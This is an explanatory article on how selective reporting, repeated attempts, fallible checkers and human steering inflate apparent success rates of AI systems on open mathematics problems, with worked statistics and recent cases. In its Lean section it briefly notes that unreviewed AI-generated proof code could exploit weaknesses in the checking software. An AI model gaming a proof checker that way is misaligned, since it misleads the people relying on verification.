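# Selective reporting of AI successes in research mathematics: unreported failures, human steering and the true success rate

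## From problem to referee: the stages at which AI attempts are selected

Selective reporting of AI results in mathematics means publishing the problems an AI system solved and leaving out the ones it didn't. The successes are real, and *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites three sets of them from a single year. In May OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a 1946 guess about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which came out of work with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. In August OpenAI published new results on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Nobody outside the companies knows how many other problems people had put to AI systems without result.

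An *attempt* is one run of an AI system on one problem, under a stated budget, that ends in a claimed solution or in none. The *denominator* of a success rate is the number of problems or attempts, including failures, from which the reported successes came, and here it is missing. A *selection effect* is a distortion that arises because someone chose the visible cases in a way related to their outcome. *Reporting bias* is the selection effect that arises when successes are more likely than failures to become public. Neither makes a proof wrong. A proof found on the ten-thousandth attempt is as valid as one found on the first, but it gives less reason to expect the system to solve the next problem.

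### The Erdős problems and what counts as a proof

Many of the reported successes concern the Erdős problems. Paul Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who worked mainly in number theory and combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. He posed thousands of questions in papers and letters and offered prizes for some of them, from $10 to thousands of dollars. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, put a collection of them on a website for his own use. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that AI companies adopted the collection as an informal test, partly because nobody had gathered the problems in one place before and partly because language models do better in number theory and combinatorics than in most other fields. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era*, an online chart of the site's database, lists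 1,221 problems as of 17 October 2026, 576 of them resolved.

The problems differ greatly in difficulty. Specialists have tried and failed for decades to solve some of them, while others had been forgotten. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) stress in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that the label "open" on the site can mean little more than that one mathematician searched for a published solution and did not find it.

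A research-level proof establishes a statement nobody had proved before, in enough detail for a specialist to check it. There is no answer key, as there is for an olympiad puzzle, and most open problems have no object to test by computer, because they cover infinitely many cases. The proof relies on earlier papers and skips whatever specialists regard as routine. It need not be long. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems mathematicians have solved but not yet published, asked its contributors for proofs of at most eight pages. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of these took its author about two weeks at a third of his working time, and another took two people four to five months.

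### One imaginary problem

Suppose a company has a strong model and some money to spend on a problem that Bloom's site lists as open. The problem is about which sets of whole numbers can avoid a certain pattern.

The team first has to choose which of the site's about 650 open problems to try. It will pass over most of them because they are badly worded, far from anything the model handles well, or famous and probably a waste of the run's budget. It is honest and reasonable for a team with limited funds to choose problems it expects to solve, but the resulting success rate applies only to problems of that kind. Real teams have chosen in different ways. Adamczewski and Bloom describe one that took all 353 statements of Erdős problems that contributors had already translated into formal logic, regardless of how interesting they were. For their own test, Bloom picked the 68 remaining problems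 that looked hardest and most interesting.

The system now makes many attempts, say 200. The model runs inside a *harness*, a program that prompts it, gives it tools, checks its outputs and decides when to stop. Most attempts produce a wrong argument or no argument, and the harness discards them. Engineers may keep the logs to improve the system, but they gain nothing by publishing them.

Hobbyists do much the same by hand. In December 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left college before finishing, began giving OpenAI's GPT-5.2 batches of Erdős problems. According to Quanta Magazine, they found that the model made no progress if they told it the answer was unknown, so they learned to word the prompt to make the problem seem easier than it was. Each rewording after a failure starts a new attempt and is also *human steering*, which covers any human choice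 that affects the result, from choosing the problem to rewriting the final proof.

Attempts can be hard to count, even for the person who made them. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), worked with ChatGPT on a question about an optimisation method that had been open for 42 years. The model kept producing incorrect proofs. Ryu checked each one, kept the correct parts and included them in a new prompt. After about 12 hours spread over three days, he had a proof of a simplified version, and he had the full result a few days later. This could count as one long attempt or several dozen short ones, and the success rate depends on which count is used.

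At the company, perhaps 120 of the 200 runs have ended in something that looks like a proof, which is more than anyone will read. A machine filter, often the same model with a fresh prompt, checks them first and discards every output in which it finds an error. This leaves fewer proofs for the team's own mathematicians to check. Feng and colleagues, a team led from Google DeepMind, say they could not have evaluated outputs on every open problem themselves. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, an agent built on Google's Gemini model, on 700 open Erdős problems, and its built-in verifier passed 212 responses. Of the 200 that people could mark clearly right or wrong, 137 were fundamentally flawed, so the filter was loose. A filter can also discard a correct proof, and this tends to go unnoticed because people seldom look through the discards.

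Suppose nine proofs survive. A researcher skims them, sets aside any that look shaky or clumsy, and picks the most promising, possibly after asking the model to fill in a step. This is reasonable, because the next reader will be a busy specialist, and a bad manuscript could make them less willing to help. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) frankly describes this stage for an internal model that the company ran on First Proof's first ten problems. For some problems, the company presented the "best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment". Its staff also sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful earlier, and asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts commented. One proof for each of ten problems therefore reflects more than ten attempts.

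### Refereeing, and how much of it Lean can replace

The chosen proof goes to a referee, a mathematician from the same specialty who reads the argument step by step and judges whether it holds. For the second round of First Proof, Abouzaid and colleagues recruited 30 referees to grade 39 AI solutions to ten problems, with two or three assigned to each solution. The referees could rate a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. Revisions counted as minor if the referee would trust a competent specialist to fix the gap without anyone checking the fix. The referees gave most weight to correctness but also commented on novelty, exposition and citations.

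AI proofs are awkward to referee. In the same reports, the referees repeatedly complained that solutions treated routine steps in great detail and hurried over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result. Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, adds that a human author usually leaves traces of difficulty that show a reader where to slow down, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, while a polished AI text may have none.

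Few people can referee these proofs, and they do it for journals as volunteers, largely without credit. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) reports that even before AI, journals took months to years to reach a decision, and that mathematics was among the slower fields. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or is going to read. Referees therefore see only the proofs that pass the earlier stages, and their acceptance rate applies only to those proofs.

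Referees discard wrong proofs. OpenAI at first thought its proof for one First Proof problem was likely correct, but withdrew that judgement after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by the community. Experts also set aside correct proofs because the result is already known or because the proof doesn't answer the intended question. Of the 200 graded Aletheia responses, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 addressed the problem as Erdős intended it. Those 13 are 6.5% of the graded responses and less than 2% of the 700 problems. Feng and colleagues spent more time checking whether solutions were already in the literature and addressed the intended problem than on any other step. During these checks, their count of new solutions fell from nine to five.

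Lean, a programming language and proof checker, can do part of the referee's job. A person or an AI system writes both the statement and the proof in Lean, and a core program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions and axioms. If the kernel accepts a proof that uses only Lean's three standard axioms and no placeholder for a missing step, the formal statement is a theorem. Unreviewed proofs from an AI system need extra care because their code could exploit a weakness in the software. For the riskiest cases, *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, describes Comparator, a tool that rebuilds the proof in an isolated environment and confirms that it proves exactly the statement a trusted person supplied. The reader must still trust the logic, the kernel, Comparator with its isolated environment, and the person who wrote the statement.

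That person is the most likely source of error. The Lean community's guidelines, *Did you prove it?*, point out that anyone can write down a complicated formula, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it without proving anything about the Riemann hypothesis. They require a Lean expert to confirm that the formula matches the claim whenever Lean's main library does not already contain the statement. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked a Lean forum whether an AI's formal proof of one Erdős problem was a big deal, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone should first confirm the statement was the right one.

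The results on the 353 formal statements support this worry. The team resolved nine of them, all with valid proofs, and Adamczewski and Bloom traced those nine to seven Erdős problems. Four were settled beyond doubt. Whether a fifth was settled depends on how one reads "density". The last two are still open, because the agent settled only two of the three parts of one and only a variant of the other.

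A Lean proof does not show whether a result is new, whether it matters, or how the system found it. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate questions that each need their own evidence. A test that accepts only Lean proofs can also count a correct argument as a failure, because only a small part of the research literature exists in Lean and a model may find an argument that it cannot write formally.

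### The announcement

Suppose the referee approves the proof, but the company has also tried 60 other problems from the same list and solved none of them. A press release about those failures would interest few people and wouldn't help the product. Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon in January that users and companies that make no substantial progress have little reason to report it, and that negative reports spread less widely than positive ones. He told Quanta Magazine that AI models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

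Some groups do publish their failures. On Tao's advice, Feng and colleagues prominently reported the counts from their grading. OpenAI posted its proof attempts for all ten First Proof problems, including the one it later considered wrong. But outsiders had set those problems in public, so everyone already knew how many there were. When a company picks its own problems in private, outsiders have no such count to check its results against.

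### Four questions in one

Asking how good an AI system is at research mathematics combines at least four questions: whether it can ever solve a given kind of problem, how often it does, how much that costs, and how much human help it needs. A valid proof of an open problem shows only that the system can solve such a problem, which is very useful to know if the problem is hard. If one company needed 200 attempts and a month of a specialist's time to get a proof, and another got the same proof by spending $200 on a single attempt with a one-line prompt, their announcements could be identical word for word.

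In an essay that grew out of his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, Tao writes the claim that AI can do mathematics as a sentence with blanks to fill in: some tools, at some expense, with some human supervision, can accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. The claim is weak if the blanks are filled in modestly, but an ambitious version would upset how the profession works. People who disagree about what AI can do may therefore have different versions of the claim in mind.

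Tao's essay is about what mathematicians should value if capable AI systems arrive, and it assumes for the sake of argument that they will. It also explains why the public record is a poor guide to how well current systems perform. Most of the evidence did not come from controlled conditions, and "successes are announced and failures are not". Reports often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human scaffolding, the compute used, and the degree to which earlier literature contaminates the problem. Tao does not try to supply this missing information. Without the number of attempts, nobody can calculate the success rate. Similarly, readers need to know the compute to judge the cost, and the scaffolding to judge how much humans helped. Tao commends the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which asks mathematicians to disclose their use of such tools. Adamczewski and Bloom call the announced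 solutions "a numerator without a denominator". They also object that different models are seldom tested on the same problems, so nobody can tell which is better or when any of them first became able to solve such problems.

Contamination, the presence of a problem's solution or most of it in the literature on which a model was trained, can undermine even the claim that a model can ever solve a research problem. On Christmas morning 2025 Barreto posted an AI proof of Erdős problem 333, believing it to be the first time a language model had resolved an Erdős problem entirely by itself. Within hours another user of the site pointed out that Erdős had published a resolution in 1977. Cases like that are easy to classify once someone finds the paper. Many are less clear, since a model may combine known techniques in a new way, as human mathematicians do all the time. Adamczewski and Bloom concede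 that it can be hard to judge where a given solution falls between copying and discovery.

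## How selection changes a success rate, in formulas and worked numbers

Anyone can calculate how far the public record overstates a team's success rate if they know how many attempts the team made, how its filters work and which results it published. Outsiders seldom have this information for real systems, but invented figures can still show how each distortion works and how large it can get.

### Repeated attempts

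Let p be the probability that a system solves a particular problem in one attempt, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no effect on the others, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 2%, a single attempt fails 49 times out of 50. Twenty attempts produce at least one success 33% of the time, and 200 attempts do so 98% of the time. If the team announces that its system solved the problem, the announcement is true, but a reader can't tell from it whether p was 2% or 98%.

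For a list of problems, the *single-attempt rate* is the share that the system solves when it attempts each problem once. The *solved-within-k rate*, which machine-learning researchers call pass@k, is the share that it solves at least once when it attempts each problem k times. Putting the single-attempt rate into the formula as p gives the solved-within-k rate only if every problem is equally hard for the system.

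In an invented list of 1,000 problems, the system has p = 0.001 on 950 of them and p = 0.2 on the other 50. One round of attempts should solve about 950 × 0.001 + 50 × 0.2 = 10.95 problems, a single-attempt rate of 1.1%. Twenty rounds should solve 950 × (1 − 0.999^20) + 50 × (1 − 0.8^20) problems, or about 19 hard ones and 49 easy ones, which is 6.8% of the list. Using the pooled 1.1% for every problem gives 1 − 0.989^20, or about 20%, nearly three times too high.

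| Attempts per problem | Share of the invented list solved | Share predicted from the pooled 1.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| 20 | 6.8% | 20% |
| 100 | 14% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 65% | over 99.9% |

The gap arises because the system has solved nearly all 50 easy problems after 20 rounds, but the pooled formula still gives every unsolved problem a 1.1% chance per attempt. With two or more attempts per problem, the pooled figure is too high whenever the problems differ in p, because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p and its average across the problems is higher than its value at the average p. For the same reason, a reader who sees the 6.8% and solves the pooled formula for p gets 0.35%, about a third of the true single-attempt rate.

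Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in repeated attempts by the Pythia family of language models at 128 mathematics problems. They measured each success rate's shortfall from certainty by its negative logarithm. On each problem, the shortfall shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, k, as the formula implies. For the success rate averaged over all the problems, it shrank much more slowly, as a power of k. They proved that the slow decline comes from problems with p close to zero. If the density of problems near zero behaves like C × p^(b−1), the shortfall after many attempts behaves like C × Γ(b) × k^(−b), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same law for the share of problems left unsolved.

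Two sets of problems can have the same single-attempt success rate but very different unsolved shares after repeated attempts. If p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the single-attempt rate is 50% and the unsolved share after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so ten attempts leave about 9% of the problems unsolved. If every problem has p = 0.5, the single-attempt rate is also 50%, but ten attempts leave only about 0.1% unsolved.

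The ranking of two systems can therefore depend on the number of attempts, k. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical case with three problems. The first system solves them with probabilities 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and the second with probabilities 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. With one attempt per problem, the first system solves 53% of the problems on average and the second solves 13%. With 20 attempts, the first solves 67% and the second 84%, because the first system's 0.001 chance barely improves while all three of the second system's chances rise substantially.

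### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts at each problem and count the problems solved, but the result varies a lot from one test to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that is now standard. They needed it for Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. The tester makes n attempts at each problem, with n at least as large as k, counts the c correct ones, and calculates

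1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. Averaging the result over the problems gives the estimate of pass@k.

Suppose a system makes ten attempts at a problem and two are correct. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 56 of them miss both correct attempts, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The estimator is unbiased, meaning right on average, because each group of k independent attempts has probability (1 − p)^k of failing completely, so the share of all-failure groups also averages (1 − p)^k. Chen and colleagues warn against estimating p as c/n and putting that into 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives 67% in this example. They show that this shortcut gives too low a result on average, even when n is more than five times k. Pooling different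 problems has the opposite effect and makes pass@k too high.

Chen and colleagues had Codex make 200 attempts at each of 164 programming problems. It solved 28.8% with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. The best "temperature", a setting that makes outputs more varied as it rises, depended on the number of attempts, k. For one of the smaller versions, a low temperature gave the best result with one attempt and a high one gave the best result with 100, since varied attempts are more likely to include a success and extra failures don't lower pass@k. A team that tunes its system for many attempts may therefore lower its single-attempt rate.

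These calculations assume that attempts are independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains that the estimator needs n separate draws from the model on the same prompt, with n reasonably large compared with k. People working on an open problem rarely retry in that way. If the system reaches the same dead end each time, 20 attempts may be little more likely to succeed than one. With p = 5%, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 64% if they are independent, but 5% if they all succeed or fail together.

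A person can also improve later attempts by intervening between them, as Ernest Ryu did when he put the correct parts of ChatGPT's failed proofs into his next prompt. Suppose p starts at 1% and this help raises it by one percentage point each time, to 20% on the twentieth attempt. The chance of at least one success in the twenty attempts is then about 90%, compared with 18% if p had stayed at 1%.

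### Filters and convincing errors

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k outputs is correct, even if nobody could have identified the correct one. Chen and colleagues compare it to having an oracle pick the best output. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of their problems with one attempt and 77.5% when they used the tests to pick the best of 100 outputs. When they instead submitted the output to which the model had assigned the highest probability per word or word-piece, it solved 44.5%. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) separately models how often a correct answer is among the outputs and how often the checker's top-scored output is correct.

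Most research teams have a fallible checker. In a hypothetical example, a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are correct. The checker passes 18 of the correct outputs (90%) and 49 of the 980 wrong ones (5%). Referees receive these 67 outputs and find 27% of them correct, compared with 2% of all 1,000.

In general, let q be the share of outputs that are correct, s the share of correct outputs that pass and f the share of wrong outputs that pass. By Bayes' theorem, the share of passed outputs that are correct is

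qs / (qs + (1 − q)f)

The filter multiplies the odds that an output is correct by s/f, which is 18 here, so odds of 20 to 980 become 18 to 49. If the system is right only 0.2% of the time, as it might be on harder problems, then 3.5% of the outputs that the same checker passes to referees are correct.

A second checker of the same quality would raise the share of correct outputs from 27% to 87% if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. But the second checker is often the same model with a new prompt, and it tends to pass the same wrong proofs again. If it passes 80% of the errors the first one missed, the share rises only to 29%.

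Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, examined what happens when a system keeps trying until an output passes a checker. More attempts don't make the checker more reliable, so the accuracy of the final answer can't rise above the share of passed outputs that are correct. In the invented case this limit is 27%, whatever the budget. With enough attempts, the system will produce a "proof" that passes even for a problem it has no chance of solving. A checker that lets through 5% of wrong outputs will pass at least one of 20 wrong outputs with probability 64%, and at least one of 100 with probability above 99%.

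They tested the idea on programming tasks, with the usual tests as the fallible checker and a larger hidden set of tests as the truth. False passes became more common as the number of attempts grew, even though each attempt was independent of the last. This was again because the tasks were a mixture of easy and hard ones. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and passing answers to the remaining hard tasks were more likely to be wrong. When they scored a correct answer as a gain of one and a false pass as a loss of four, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even with free computing.

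The same thing happens with the invented list of 1,000 problems if the system stops working on a problem as soon as the checker passes an output. After one round, 17% of the passed outputs are correct. After 20 rounds, the system has a passed output for about 665 problems, but only about 52 of those outputs (8%) are correct.

Teams often go further and send out only the most convincing output. They have to choose it by signs of correctness such as fluency, detail and confidence, and a few of many wrong proofs will show these signs unusually strongly. Suppose a judge scores each proof, and the scores of wrong proofs follow a bell curve, while those of correct proofs follow the same curve shifted up by two standard deviations. Given one correct proof and one wrong one, the judge scores the correct one higher 92% of the time, but given one correct proof among 50, the judge ranks it first only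 about 42% of the time. Otherwise the judge picks the most convincing of the 49 wrong proofs, and the next reader will also find its error harder to catch than an ordinary one.

A Lean check makes f zero, provided the formal statement is the right one. Every proof that passes is then correct, so choosing the most convincing one does no harm. Stroebl and colleagues class proof checkers as oracles for this reason. They are less concerned about a checker that sometimes rejects correct answers, because the system can try again. But when f is zero, the formula gives 100% for any q above zero, so q can't be inferred from the verified proofs alone. Eighteen verified proofs could have come from 1,000 outputs or from a million.

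### Publishing successes and leaving out failures

Publication also filters results. Let r be the true success rate, a the share of successes that become public and b the share of failures that do. The success rate in the public record is ra / (ra + (1 − r)b), so the odds of success in the record are the true odds multiplied by a/b.

Suppose teams make 1,000 attempts and 20 succeed. They publish all 20 successes and 1% of the 980 failures, or about ten. A reader who counts the published reports would calculate a success rate of 20/30, or 67%, when the true rate is 2%.

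| Share of failures published | Apparent rate when the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 1% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 0% | 100% |

A reader who doesn't know a/b can't correct the reported rate for selection. If all successes become public, a system with a true success rate of 0.5% will appear to succeed about a third of the time when 1% of its failures are public. A system with a true rate of 2% will appear to succeed about as often when 4% of its failures are public.

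The distortions also multiply. If a team makes 20 attempts at each of the 1,000 invented problems, then reports all 68 it solved and 1% of the 932 it didn't, the apparent success rate is 88%, compared with a single-attempt rate of 1.1%.

An accurate count can still overstate the success rate if counting stops at the first success. Suppose many teams, each with a chance p = 2% of solving any given problem, try one problem after another and write up their work as soon as they solve one. A team that succeeds on its twelfth problem reports one success in 12. The average of the reported rates is p/(1 − p) × ln(1/p), or about 8%, four times the true rate. Dividing the total number of successes by the total number of problems removes this bias, but only if teams that gave up without a success also report their counts.

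### A rate belongs to the list that was tried

On the invented list, 5% of the problems were easy for the system, and its single-attempt success rate was 1.1%. A team good at spotting such problems might compile a list on which 45% are easy. The same system would then score 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.55 × 0.001, or 9.1%. On a list with no easy problems, it would score 0.1%.

Real lists can differ at least as much. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, Tao says the Erdős problems vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude", so a success rate over all the open ones would depend heavily on how many of them were forgotten problems. If researchers had measured a system's success rate at each level of difficulty, a reader could calculate its overall rate for a different list. Those measurements are hard to make with open problems, because nobody knows how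 difficult a problem is until someone has solved it.

Solving problems also leaves a harder list. After 20 rounds on the invented list, 932 problems are still open, and nearly all of them are hard. If the team starts again on these with the same system, its single-attempt success rate will be about 0.11%, a tenth of the original rate. Someone who compared the two rates without knowing that the list had changed might think the system had become worse.

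A team can also change its list of problems after seeing the results. Suppose it tries 100 problems, solves five, and then excludes 40 of the failures as badly worded or unsuited to the system. Its success rate rises from 5/100 (5%) to 5/60 (8.3%). Some of these exclusions may be justified, but a fair rule would also apply to the solved problems, and the team would have to set it before knowing the outcomes.

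### The price of the winning run and the price of the search

If an attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is c/p. With a hypothetical cost of $50 per attempt and p = 2%, a success costs $2,500 on average, which is 50 times the cost of the successful run alone. Adamczewski and Bloom report a similar gap for a real system. Its two successful runs cost $218 and $247, but they estimate the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000.

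Checking adds to the cost. In the filter example, 1,000 attempts at $50 each cost $50,000. If a specialist's time costs $300 per output, reading the 67 outputs that passed the filter adds $20,100. The whole search then costs about $3,900 for each of the 18 correct proofs that referees saw, though the announcement could still truthfully give the cost of a proof as $50.

The cost per solution also rises as the search continues. On the invented list of 1,000 problems, the first round of attempts costs $50,000 and solves about 11 problems, at roughly $4,600 each. By the twentieth round, each further solution costs about $43,000, even if the team stops spending on problems it has solved. *More Bang for the Buck* converts pass@k into a measure of how many different problems a system solves for a given total cost, which shows this rise.

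### What a partly known denominator allows

Outsiders can sometimes put an upper limit on the denominator of a success rate without knowing its exact value. Suppose a company announces nine solutions from a public list of 650 open problems. It can't have tried more than 650 problems, so it solved at least 1.4% of those it tried. It may have tried each problem many times, so limiting the number of attempts requires other information, such as a budget. If the company spent $1 million and each attempt cost at least $50, it made at most 20,000 attempts, and at least 0.045% of them succeeded.

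Admitted failures set an upper limit on the success rate. A company that has solved one problem and admits to failing on 60 others has a success rate of at most one in 61, or 1.6%, and a lower one if it has other failures it hasn't reported. Where some outcomes are unclear, counting them all as failures and then all as successes gives the lowest and highest possible rates. If a team tried 200 problems, solved six, failed on 170 and has 24 ungraded answers, its success rate is between 3% and 15%.

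These limits describe attempts that have already taken place. Estimating the underlying probability of success also requires an allowance for luck, and this is possible even when the system has solved nothing. If n independent attempts have all failed, the highest value of p that remains plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one at which such a run of failures would happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

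p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this limit for small medical trials in which no patient has yet suffered a particular side effect. For n above 30, the limit is close to 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this approximation to surgeons who had seen no complications and might conclude that there would never be any.

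With 68 failures and no success, the upper limit on p is 4.3%. With 200 failures it is 1.5%, and ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 failures in a row. If p is exactly at the limit after n failures, another n attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. So 200 failed attempts at a problem are compatible with a value of p at which 200 more would very probably solve it.

When the problems differ in difficulty, the limit still holds for the average p, because for a given average, all the attempts are most likely to fail when their chances of success are equal. The limit doesn't hold if the attempts tend to fail together, or if someone has selected the failures. For the company with one success and 60 failures, the corresponding limit is about 7.5%. Leaving out the success and applying the formula to the 60 failures would wrongly give 4.9%.

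### The file drawer

Psychologists have worried about unreported failures since at least 1979, when Rosenthal's *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results* gave the problem its name. By convention, they call a result significant if luck alone would produce one at least that strong no more than 5% of the time. If researchers run 1,000 studies of effects that don't exist, about 50 will be significant by luck. In the extreme case that Rosenthal described, journals are "filled with the 5% of the studies that show Type I errors" (false alarms like these), and the other 95% stay in file drawers.

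Rosenthal calculated how many unpublished null results it would take to cancel a published finding, and considered the finding safe if that number was implausibly large. Scargle (1999), in *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference*, objected that this method assumes the unpublished studies show no effect on average. Their average is slightly negative, because researchers have already taken out the lucky positive results. In Scargle's model of 1,000 studies of a nonexistent effect, the 50 published ones have a combined p-value of about 10^(−48), which is the probability of evidence at least this strong if there were no effect and no selection. The model has 19 unpublished studies for every published one, but by Rosenthal's method it would take about 78 per published study to cancel the finding. A reader who thought at most 50 per published study could be hidden would therefore trust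 a finding that is pure luck.

Scargle also lists 14 steps between carrying out a study and including it in a review, and the result can influence a person's decision at any of them. He considers the combined effect unknowable. The ratio a/b is just as hard to know for AI systems unless the teams publish complete logs.

Researchers have measured the effect in a few fields. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, in which researchers left about two-thirds of the null results unwritten. It also cites a comparison in psychology, where 96% of 152 standard papers reported positive results, against 44% of 71 Registered Reports, a format in which the journal guarantees publication whatever the outcome. If selective publication explained the whole difference, a/b would be about 30, and the same ratio would make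 a 2% success rate look like 38%. This estimate is rough because the two kinds of paper may also test different kinds of hypothesis.

*Common Misteaks*, a website on statistical errors, quotes a Cochrane review of clinical trials which found that positive results are published more often and sooner. If AI teams also report failures later than successes, an early count would overstate the success rate even if they eventually reported every failure.

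Uri Simonsohn, on the statistics blog Data Colada, distinguishes the file drawer, in which researchers leave out whole studies, from p-hacking, in which they leave out analyses that didn't reach significance. Similarly, a team using AI for mathematics can leave out the problems it failed to solve, as well as the 199 failed attempts that came before a solution.

The analogy fails for the published results themselves, because a correct proof stays correct however many failures preceded it. A significant experiment counts as evidence because luck would rarely produce it, and that is no longer true once enough people have tried. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) defines a "null result gap" as the share of hypotheses that a literature presents as successful minus the share that hold up. It estimates the gap in psychology at 56 percentage points (92% minus 36%) and suggests that the gap may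 be much smaller in parts of mathematics. The gap is zero for proofs that Lean has checked against the right statement.

The number of failures still matters for proofs that only people have checked. If the 67 outputs in the filter example go to referees who miss the error in one wrong proof out of ten, the referees will accept about five wrong proofs along with the 18 correct ones. Their approval is less reliable when a system sends them more wrong proofs for each correct one.

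Hiding failures also misleads people about different things in the two settings. A well-run experiment that finds no effect is evidence that the effect is absent or small, so hiding it distorts what people believe about the effect. A failed attempt at a proof is hardly any evidence that the theorem is false, but it is evidence about how often the system succeeds, and people who don't see it will misjudge that rate.

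Rosenthal asked how many hidden failures would change a conclusion, and for success rates the number can be calculated exactly. If a team announces S successes, its true success rate is below r when it has more than S/r − S unreported failures. For ten successes and a rate of 1%, the threshold is 990 failures. It would be hard to believe that psychologists had run and hidden 990 studies of one effect, because each study needs its own participants and staff. But at $50 an attempt, 990 failed runs of an AI system cost $49,500, and a company can run them all at the same time.

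## Single announced results: what they show and what they leave out

A company that announces one solved problem, or a short list picked from a longer one, shows that such a success is possible but not how often it happens. A medical case report on a single patient has the same limit, because the doctor chose the patient for having an unusual illness or recovery. OpenAI made three such announcements between May and September 2026, and each time it disclosed something different about the attempts behind the result.

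### The unit distance conjecture, May 2026

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement was a square grid, spaced so that many diagonal steps had length one, as well as some horizontal and vertical ones. The number of such pairs grows as n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. Because C/log log n shrinks to zero as n grows, the count grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better.

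On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had found arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs at distance one, for infinitely many n and a fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. The construction generalises an older one based on a square grid, whose points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with richer number systems from algebraic number theory, in which many more differences have length one.

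OpenAI said it had been evaluating the model on "a collection of Erdős problems". In the OpenAI Podcast episode *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem*, Hongxun Wu, one of the researchers, called it "a selected subset" that the team used to find the upper limit of the model's ability. Neither description includes the number of problems or the selection criteria, so outsiders can't calculate what share the model solved.

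The researchers described an ordinary ChatGPT setup for the run, with web access and the option of running code. OpenAI had not built a harness to search through proof strategies. The researchers recalled that the model began by looking up "unit" in the Cambridge dictionary. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, a companion paper to the proof, Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians write that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and that people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the exposition. "One shot" here means that a single response contained the whole argument, not that the model succeeded on its first attempt.

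After checking the proof, OpenAI ran its models on the problem again with varying amounts of test-time compute, the computing a model uses while it works on an answer, and published a chart of the success rates. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* notes that even with the most compute, the model solved the problem only about half the time. At that rate, five independent attempts would produce at least one proof about 97% of the time, so the announced proof was not a rare success among thousands of failures. But OpenAI measured this rate on the unit distance problem because the model had already solved it. The result doesn't show how often the model would solve the other problems in the collection, and the rate was presumably much lower on those it failed to solve.

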